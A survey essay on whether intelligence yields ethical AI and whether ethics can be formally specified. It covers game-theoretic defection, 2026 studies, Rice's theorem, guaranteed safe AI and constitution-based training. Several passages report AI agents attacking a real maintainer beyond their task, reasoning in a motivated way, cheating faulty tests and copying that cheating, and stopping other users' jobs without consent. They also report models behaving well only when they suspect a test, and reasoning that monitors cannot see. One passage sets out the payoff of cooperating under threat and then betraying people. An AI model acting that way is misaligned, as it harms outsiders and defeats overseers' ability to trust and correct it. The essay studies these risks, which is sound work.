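The blogger nostalgebraist couldn't imagine brilliant AIs failing to notice that ruthlessly undercutting one another left them all worse off. Steven Byrnes replies in *Response to nostalgebraist* that AIs could notice this and cooperate without any kindness. Companies generally don't care about each other's profits, but they work together all the time. They write detailed contracts, put money in escrow, inspect each other's accounts and ask around about a partner's record.

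Byrnes concedes that kindness has advantages, since two firms that cared about each other's profits would need fewer lawyers. But he thinks advanced AIs could rely on contracts instead, or could even jointly design a successor and hand everything over to it. He also points to highly capable sociopaths, who can rise to the top of a profession without guilt or compassion.

Contracts between companies work because courts can enforce them. Byrnes notes that where courts are less reliable, business partners share drinks and meet each other's families before doing business. No court could enforce a contract against an AI more powerful than any government. Several AIs that could punish one another would have reason to keep agreements among themselves, but not necessarily with humans.

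Byrnes expects an AI without built-in kindness to cooperate with people while cooperation serves its interests and to betray them as soon as it doesn't. Bostrom similarly warns that an AI whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible might behave well for years, then destroy humanity once doing so would let it calculate more digits.

Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds, and people will switch an AI off if it defects in the first 10 but can't do anything to it after that. If each round counts equally, the AI gets 5 by defecting at once and 300 by always cooperating. If it cooperates for 10 rounds and then defects, it gets 30 + 450 = 480. During those first 10 rounds, nobody could distinguish it from an AI that would always cooperate.

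Self-interest can sometimes lead to more than temporary cooperation. Bostrom points out that an agent may lose good deals if nobody trusts it. It might therefore change its final goals so that it values keeping its commitments for their own sake, and let others inspect its code to confirm the change. It would then keep its word even after the balance of power changed. This is probably the most promising route from self-interest to something like real ethics. However, the agent has to make the change while it still needs partners, and they have to be able to verify it.

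An AI might also be unsure whether it is the most powerful agent around. It could meet another superintelligence in space, or suspect that it lives in a simulation run by one. Bostrom says we don't yet understand how such possibilities would affect the AI's plans. It might treat us well in case a stronger agent is watching, but only if it has reason to think that agent cares how it treats us.

### How AI systems behaved in 2026

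On 28 July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that AI agents it was testing on a cybersecurity challenge had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of these were among the 43 runs of its model Claude Mythos 5, which had internet access and no cyber safeguards. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

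In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack with a simulator in place of the internet. They took a summary of the model's work so far and added pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer. With about four pieces of evidence, Mythos 5, when asked, usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. With 16, it still attacked in every sample when left to continue. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models they tested often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would cause harm.

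When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for saying no. For example, it inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer must be an AI, although human programmers use such files too. Every bad reason the investigators found, in any model, favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning and think it served the goal of completing the task, though they admit their evidence for the cause is indirect.

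This is a problem for anyone who, like Morari, expects knowledge of harm to prevent it. Morari says that a gap between ethical knowledge and action is a lack of intelligence, but Mythos 5 could recognise the harm when asked and was capable enough to plan the attack. The replay is weak evidence about self-interest, though, because the model had no continuing relationship with the maintainer and apparently had no goal beyond finishing its task.

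*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on how agents influence one another. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass, and instructions not to cheat. An honest agent could fail the test or report it as faulty. In the main model tested, 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that had seen only honest work.

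Waser expects a rational community to punish unethical members, which should deter the others. In one of Vaid's experiments, telling agents that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance and that the cheat's author had been penalised reduced copying from 96 per cent to 68 per cent. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

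A group of agents can therefore settle into cheating as well as into honesty, just as two players can get stuck in permanent defection. The outcome also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. But cheating to pass a faulty test breaks a rule without obviously hurting anyone, and the agents may have copied a teammate only because they could see from its code how to pass.

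Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested agents whose users wanted different things from a shared resource. They compared a single agent that served everyone with a team in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could send messages. The study covered 77 scenarios and five models. For two Claude models, the average scores in three of the four settings were:

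| Setting | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget (% of best possible value) | Opus 5 | 64 | 30 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 32 | 12 |
| Code waiting to be merged before a deadline (% of best possible value) | Opus 5 | 92 | 81 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 93 | 78 |
| Urgent clinic appointments (% of patients handled successfully) | Opus 5 | 84 | 71 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 74 | 65 |

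In the fourth setting, agents placed a group order or booking, and one user made a special request. The single agent met the request about twice as often as the teams did.

Some of the teams' behaviour looks selfish. With the shared budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. But much of the trouble was poor coordination. As teams grew from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. In the group orders, an agent often checked out before it received the special request. Better instructions raised Opus 5's clinic teams from 71 to 95 per cent, above the single agent, so the agents could cooperate and had mostly failed to organise themselves.

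These results also bear on Waser's claim that many agents do better than one, but only weakly, because a team of copies of the same model isn't diverse in the sense he meant.

### Whether more intelligence would help

Waser and Morari make claims about *sufficiently* advanced intelligence, so they can always answer that the models of 2026 weren't advanced enough. We might instead ask whether models treat others better as they become more capable. Järviniemi and colleagues provide some evidence. In 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios, they counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The rate rose from 8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 60 per cent for the more capable Mythos 5. It also rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't attack, their reasoning mostly mentioned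 practical obstacles, which a more capable model might overcome.

Later Claude models reversed the trend. Mythos 5.1 tried in 0.3 per cent of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. This doesn't clearly support Waser, because developers can change a model's training as well as its intelligence. The newer Claude models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, which may be why they behaved well. GPT-6 Astra's 32 per cent is hard to interpret too, because its reasoning usually included the claim that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

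Even a clear trend would be weak evidence of how an agent would behave once nobody could threaten it. People can still switch off the systems in these studies, and while they can, a purely self-interested agent with enough foresight has reason to behave well. Bad behaviour by today's models doesn't refute Waser either, since a wiser agent might see a reason to cooperate that they missed. But greater foresight alone wouldn't supply that reason, because an agent that can get a payoff of 5 for ever gains nothing by settling for 3. Waser would have to show that an all-powerful agent still gets more from living with us than from replacing us, or that it would come to care about us for some other reason.

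## Can a written specification capture what ethics requires?

If intelligence alone won't make an AI treat people well, someone has to tell it what that involves. Logicians can write norms precisely and check them for conflicts. Proposals based on extrapolated volition aim to specify, with similar precision, a procedure for finding out what people want. Some philosophers think all such attempts must leave something out, because no set of rules can capture what ethics requires.

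### The case against codification

In "Virtue and Reason" (1979), John McDowell argues that no set of rules can capture what ethics requires. A kind person reliably sees what a situation calls for. She can tell, say, that one friend who jokes about his divorce wants company, while another who makes the same joke wants her to ask about it. McDowell counts this as knowledge because she isn't just lucky. But if she tried to write it down as a set of rules, she would keep meeting cases where applying them mechanically struck her as wrong. She needn't have changed her mind, because no general formula matched her view in the first place.

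McDowell uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein to question whether anyone who judges consistently must be following a rule, even one she can't state. A pupil learns to add 2, gets as far as 1,000 and continues with 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012, convinced that he is doing the same as before. We could give him a second rule that explains how to apply the first, but he could misunderstand that one too. People agree on how to continue because they share a training and a sense of what is similar to what. If even arithmetic depends on this, McDowell sees no reason to think that consistent moral judgement requires a formula.

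The example shows only that there needn't be a formula, so there might still be one, as there is for adding 2. In "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), McDowell gives a reason to doubt it. The acts we call kind may have nothing in common that we could describe without words like "kind". Lending money, refusing to lend it and saying nothing can all be kind. Someone who knew every physical fact about past kind acts, but didn't see the point of calling them kind, might be unable to predict which new acts we would call kind.

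In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), Jonathan Dancy argues that a feature that counts for an act in one case can count against it, or not count at all, in another. If I borrow a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you. But if I then find out that you stole it from a library, Dancy thinks I have no reason at all to return it to you, not even one outweighed by my reason to take it to the library. A crowd's enjoyment is usually a reason to put on a show, but it makes a public hanging worse.

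Any machine that adds up fixed scores for an act's features has trouble treating enjoyment as good at a show but bad at a hanging. If enjoyment scores +1 and a hanging scores −100, a hanging that the crowd enjoys scores −99, which is better than a hanging nobody enjoys. If we make the score for enjoyment negative instead, the machine will rank a dull show above an enjoyable one.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart found a related difficulty in the law. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers cars, but it's unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. General words have a core of clear cases and a fringe of doubtful ones, and Hart called this feature of rules "open texture". In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he explains that careful drafting can't remove the fringe, because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided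 what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. The people who banned vehicles wanted a quiet park, but they may never have considered how much quiet to give up for a child with a toy car.

Hart had already used the example in 1958, and Lon Fuller replied that year that even clear cases depend on a rule's purpose. Fuller imagined local patriots who want to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it's doubtful that the rule should exclude it.

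Rules for choosing the best option also take the options as given. *Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation to Bias Open Source AGI* (Cox, 2015) describes a class in which the philosopher Michael Sandel asked whether a doctor should kill a healthy patient to provide organs for four dying ones. A student suggested taking the organs from one of the four, who would have died anyway, and saving the other three. Sandel said this spoiled the example, but Cox thinks we should encourage exactly this kind of thinking. Good negotiators often talk to both sides until someone finds an option that nobody had listed. Cox concludes that no procedure that one party carries out alone can replace this, though an AI might learn to take part in it.

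### What rules can still do

One reply is that we can write exceptions as rules too. In the scoring example, we could add a score of −3 for enjoyment *at a hanging*. Enjoyment would then add 1 to the value of a show and subtract 2 from the value of a hanging. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue more generally in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that a principle can state the conditions under which a feature counts for or against something. So even if Dancy is right about how reasons work, ethics may still have principles.

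A written specification might still need too many exceptions. Thirty yes-or-no features can combine in more than a billion ways, and if each combination might need its own verdict, nobody could write the specification or read it. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue in "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000) that right acts must have some pattern in common. Children learn words like "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases much as adults do, which they could hardly do without such a pattern.

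That seems correct, but people can learn patterns that they can't write down. Most of us can recognise a friend's face without being able to describe it well enough for a stranger to pick it out. A trained neural network is a formula with billions of numbers in it. If a network's judgements were ever as good as those of McDowell's kind person, there would be a formula for her judgement. But nobody could read the formula and check an action against it, so it wouldn't be a specification.

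Another reply is that a specification can be useful without being complete. We can know that a laboratory machine shouldn't make smallpox without having a theory of kindness. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) suggests building DNA synthesisers that provably can't produce certain pathogens. Kornai's proposal to bind AI to Gewirth's principle had a similarly limited aim.

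Such a rule covers only the pathogens that someone thought to list. A powerful AI is also more likely than a park visitor to find a loophole in a rule. People rarely design a machine just so that it won't count as a vehicle, but a system that searches millions of plans for the one with the best score may well find one that obeys the rule's wording while defeating its purpose. Dalrymple and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

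In his 2014 survey, "Limitations and Risks of Machine Ethics", Miles Brundage argued that building ethics into machines may make good behaviour more likely but can't guarantee it, because of the nature of ethics, the limited computing power of any machine and the complexity of the world. He added that even a complete technical solution wouldn't be enough to ensure good results for society.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

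Some critics think computer science provides a stronger objection than limited computing power. In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. We can see why with the care robot that mustn't open the curtains while the user is undressed:

1. Suppose a checker could examine any robot's program and always tell us correctly whether the robot will ever break this rule.
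2. Take any program B and any input y. Write a robot program that first runs B on y while the robot stands still. If B ever finishes, the robot opens the curtains, whatever the user is wearing.
3. This robot can break the rule if B finishes on y, and it never breaks the rule if B runs for ever.
4. So the checker could tell us, for any B and y, whether B finishes.
5. But no program can do that. So there is no such checker.

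Alan Turing proved step 5 in 1936. Suppose a program A could always determine whether another program finishes. We could then write a program A′ that takes any program's code and uses A to check whether that program finishes when given its own code as input. A′ runs forever if the program finishes and stops if it doesn't. Given its own code, A′ would finish if and only if it didn't finish, which is a contradiction.

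Rice's theorem concerns what a program computes. Other questions about a program can be easy to answer. For example, *Rice's theorem*, an explanatory article on the Alignment Forum, points out that we can learn whether a program stops within five steps by running it for five steps.

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, turn the result into a moral problem. An engineer who may be a saboteur has written the software for a railway switch, and a robot guard has the complete code. The guard should release her if the software never sends a trolley towards people working on the track, and otherwise keep her in custody. One choice is clearly right and chance plays no part, but no program can make the right choice for every piece of software she might have written. This remains true even if she truthfully promises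 that her software always runs quickly. Englert and colleagues make no claim about whether a human guard could do better.

The robot could instead refuse to install any software that doesn't come with a proof of safety that it can check. If its proof system is sound, it will never install a dangerous program, but it will reject some safe programs because they have no such proof. If every safe program had one, the robot could search for a proof and for a dangerous run at the same time, and one search would always succeed. The robot could then decide whether any program is safe, which is impossible. Rejecting a few safe programs does the railway little harm, but a similar error could keep an honest engineer in jail.

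*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) uses Turing's result to argue more broadly that a machine can't determine in advance whether it will ever find an answer to a problem, and that the only way to find out is to run the machine. This is true of some programs but not of most useful ones. For example, a program that goes through a list once will stop at the end. Designers can also give a machine a time limit and a safe action to take when time runs out.

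### Programs built to be provable

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge made the main reply to such arguments, responding to a paper that used computability theory to argue that nobody could contain a superintelligence. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* argues that although no procedure can check every program for safety, we can still reason about individual programs and design AI systems to behave predictably. An online discussion, *design implement and verify*, adds that programmers develop an understanding of why a program works as they write it, rather than picking a program at random and then asking whether it works.

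Suppose the care robot's program contains just one command that opens the curtains, and runs it only after a test finds that the user is dressed. Then the robot never opens them when the test finds the user undressed, however complicated the rest of the program is. The same method works on larger programs. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues used Isabelle to prove that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The proof took about 20 person-years, even though they had designed the 8,700 lines of code with the proof in mind.

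*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to neural networks. An ordinary network does a fixed amount of calculation for each input, so it always finishes. In principle, we could test it on every possible input, but an input of 300 bits has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe. It is much easier to add a second program, the judge, which checks each output and replaces any that fails with a safe default answer. If the judge always finishes, the whole system is certain to meet the judge's criteria, even if nobody understands the network.

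But an agent runs its network repeatedly, and a judge that approves each output separately may miss the outputs' combined effect. For example, a limit of £100 per purchase would allow a thousand purchases of £99. An agent that runs in a loop might also never stop, so Melo and colleagues want every system to have a built-in limit on its number of steps.

*Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) recommends teaching students to check companies' claims against Rice's theorem, because the guarantees of program-checking tools "can never be total". This is a good warning about anyone who claims to sell a tool that can check all software, but it doesn't apply to a proof about one program, which can cover everything that program's specification requires.

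### Meeting a specification and having the right one

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification is what people need. In 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus landed at Warsaw in a crosswind on a wet runway. Its software allowed reverse thrust only when both main landing gear legs carried enough weight, so that pilots could not use it in the air. One leg touched down about nine seconds after the other, so the plane began braking too late and ran off the end of the runway, and two people died. The software had met its specification, so proving it correct would not have prevented the accident.

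Rice's theorem and the replies to it concern only verification. Melo and colleagues assume that someone has already supplied the judge, and admit that defining it is the main difficulty in practice.

Validation is especially hard in ethics because we have to compare a specification with our own judgement, which we haven't written down. Engineers could check the Airbus's specification against whether the plane was on the ground. If we did write our judgement down, we could ask whether that document was right too. We can still derive an ethical specification's consequences and see whether we accept them, as Diamond did with Harsanyi's axioms and the coin toss.

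### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues think that high-risk AI systems should have to meet safety standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants. They argue that testing alone can't meet such standards. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, for example, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Their alternative, guaranteed safe AI, has three components, which can each be weaker or stronger:

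| Component | What it does | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicts the effects of the system's outputs | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | States which effects are acceptable | Ordinary language that an AI interprets | A formal statement of everything that safety requires |
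| Verifier | Shows how far the system meets the specification, according to the world model | Improvised tests | A proof, or a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure |

For a self-driving car, the specification might be a set of traffic and safety rules ranked by priority. The world model would describe roads, weather and other drivers. While the car is moving, monitors would check whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, the car would switch to a backup system with a smaller set of rules.

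Dalrymple and colleagues show how mistakes in the world model weaken the guarantee. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system that is safe according to the model will really be safe for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For 10,000 steps, this is about 99 per cent if ε is one in a million, but only 37 per cent if ε is one in ten thousand.

One objection is that the world is too complicated to model this well. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that an AI would have to predict the world accurately to carry out a complicated and dangerous plan, so if such an AI is possible, good enough models must be possible too. But nobody else might be able to understand the AI's own model. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a model of human behaviour may have to sacrifice either accuracy or clarity. They suggest allowing for a range of behaviour and proving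 that the system is safe whatever people do within it. If the range is wide, this could make the system useless. For example, a car that had to be safe however suddenly pedestrians stepped into the road could hardly drive past them.

They also note that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because it lets people criticise those assumptions. In "Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety" (2024), Andrew Dickson doubts that formal verification will lead to strong guarantees. He expects proofs about AI in the physical world to cover, at best, rough approximations of its behaviour over short periods.

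Writing the specification may be even harder. When we translate a program into another programming language, the new program must do the same thing as the original and be free of certain security flaws. These requirements are largely mathematical. For a household robot, however, the proposed specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", which restates the ethical requirement instead of specifying it. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is vague, and that whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on countless facts about the world.

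Progress since 2024 has helped the verifier most. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI would take over the specialised work of writing proofs. By December 2026, AI systems were proving famous open problems in mathematics, and software could check some of the proofs line by line. A few hundred lines of code can be enough to check a proof, so people don't have to trust the AI that found it, or even understand the proof. Projects like seL4 could therefore become much cheaper.

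But even a perfect prover can't prove that a language model never gives dangerous advice if it sometimes does. One solution is to have AI write ordinary software that we can verify, and use it instead of a neural network where possible. Someone still has to supply the specification and the world model. AI can help with this too, for instance by finding cases where two proposed specifications conflict. A person then has to decide which one is right about the case, and that takes the kind of judgement that McDowell thinks no rule can replace.

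In 2026, guaranteed safe AI is still a research programme. No general-purpose model in wide use is publicly known to have such a guarantee. The approach looks most promising for narrow tasks whose requirements we can already state, such as translating code or keeping intruders out of a computer.

### Principles in ordinary language

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models mostly describes values and explains the reasons for them in ordinary English, and relies on the model's judgement to apply them. Anthropic therefore accepts much of the case against codification, but the constitution also has a short list of absolute prohibitions on some of the worst acts, such as helping to create biological weapons.

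A trained model can apply a rule according to its purpose, as Fuller wanted judges to do, so nobody has to define "harm" in advance. People who don't know formal logic can also read the constitution and object to it, which makes validation easier. But verification becomes much harder, because the constitution isn't precise enough for a proof and two careful readers may disagree about whether a reply complies with it. We can only test whether the model has learned to interpret it as intended.

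Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied how to teach a model such principles. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, fictional dilemmas in which it could achieve its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. They then compared different kinds of additional training:

| Additional training | Rate of misbehaviour (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
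| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15 |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 3 |
| The same, with almost three times as much text | About 1 |
| Examples of an AI advising *users* about ethical dilemmas, with 1/28 as much text as in the row above | About 1 |
| The same kind of advice, but without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | 19 |

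Examples of good behaviour alone didn't help much, although they closely resembled the test. Examples of the AI advising users were quite different from the test, since the AI wasn't facing the dilemma itself, but they worked as well as far more text about similar temptations and did better in a broader automated assessment of the model's behaviour. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. Anthropic's *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) also found that alignment training generalises better if a model has first learned its written specification.

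These results suggest that a model learns more from the reasons for a verdict than from the verdict alone. This fits McDowell's view that we can't apply a moral concept to new cases unless we understand its point. However, the model may have learned only to produce the kind of explanation Anthropic likes. Kutasov and colleagues similarly warn that the documents might lead a model to memorise the constitution without adopting its values.

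Low failure rates on tests are also much weaker evidence than the guarantees Dalrymple and colleagues want. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent. That would mean 3,000 failures in a million similar situations, and real situations may differ from the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on imitations of these dilemmas, hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

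Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over to new situations, at least in older models, and Lindsey wrote only about what often happens.

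If a model's good behaviour may not carry over to new situations, developers need to notice when it doesn't. One way is to read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team is therefore working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly.
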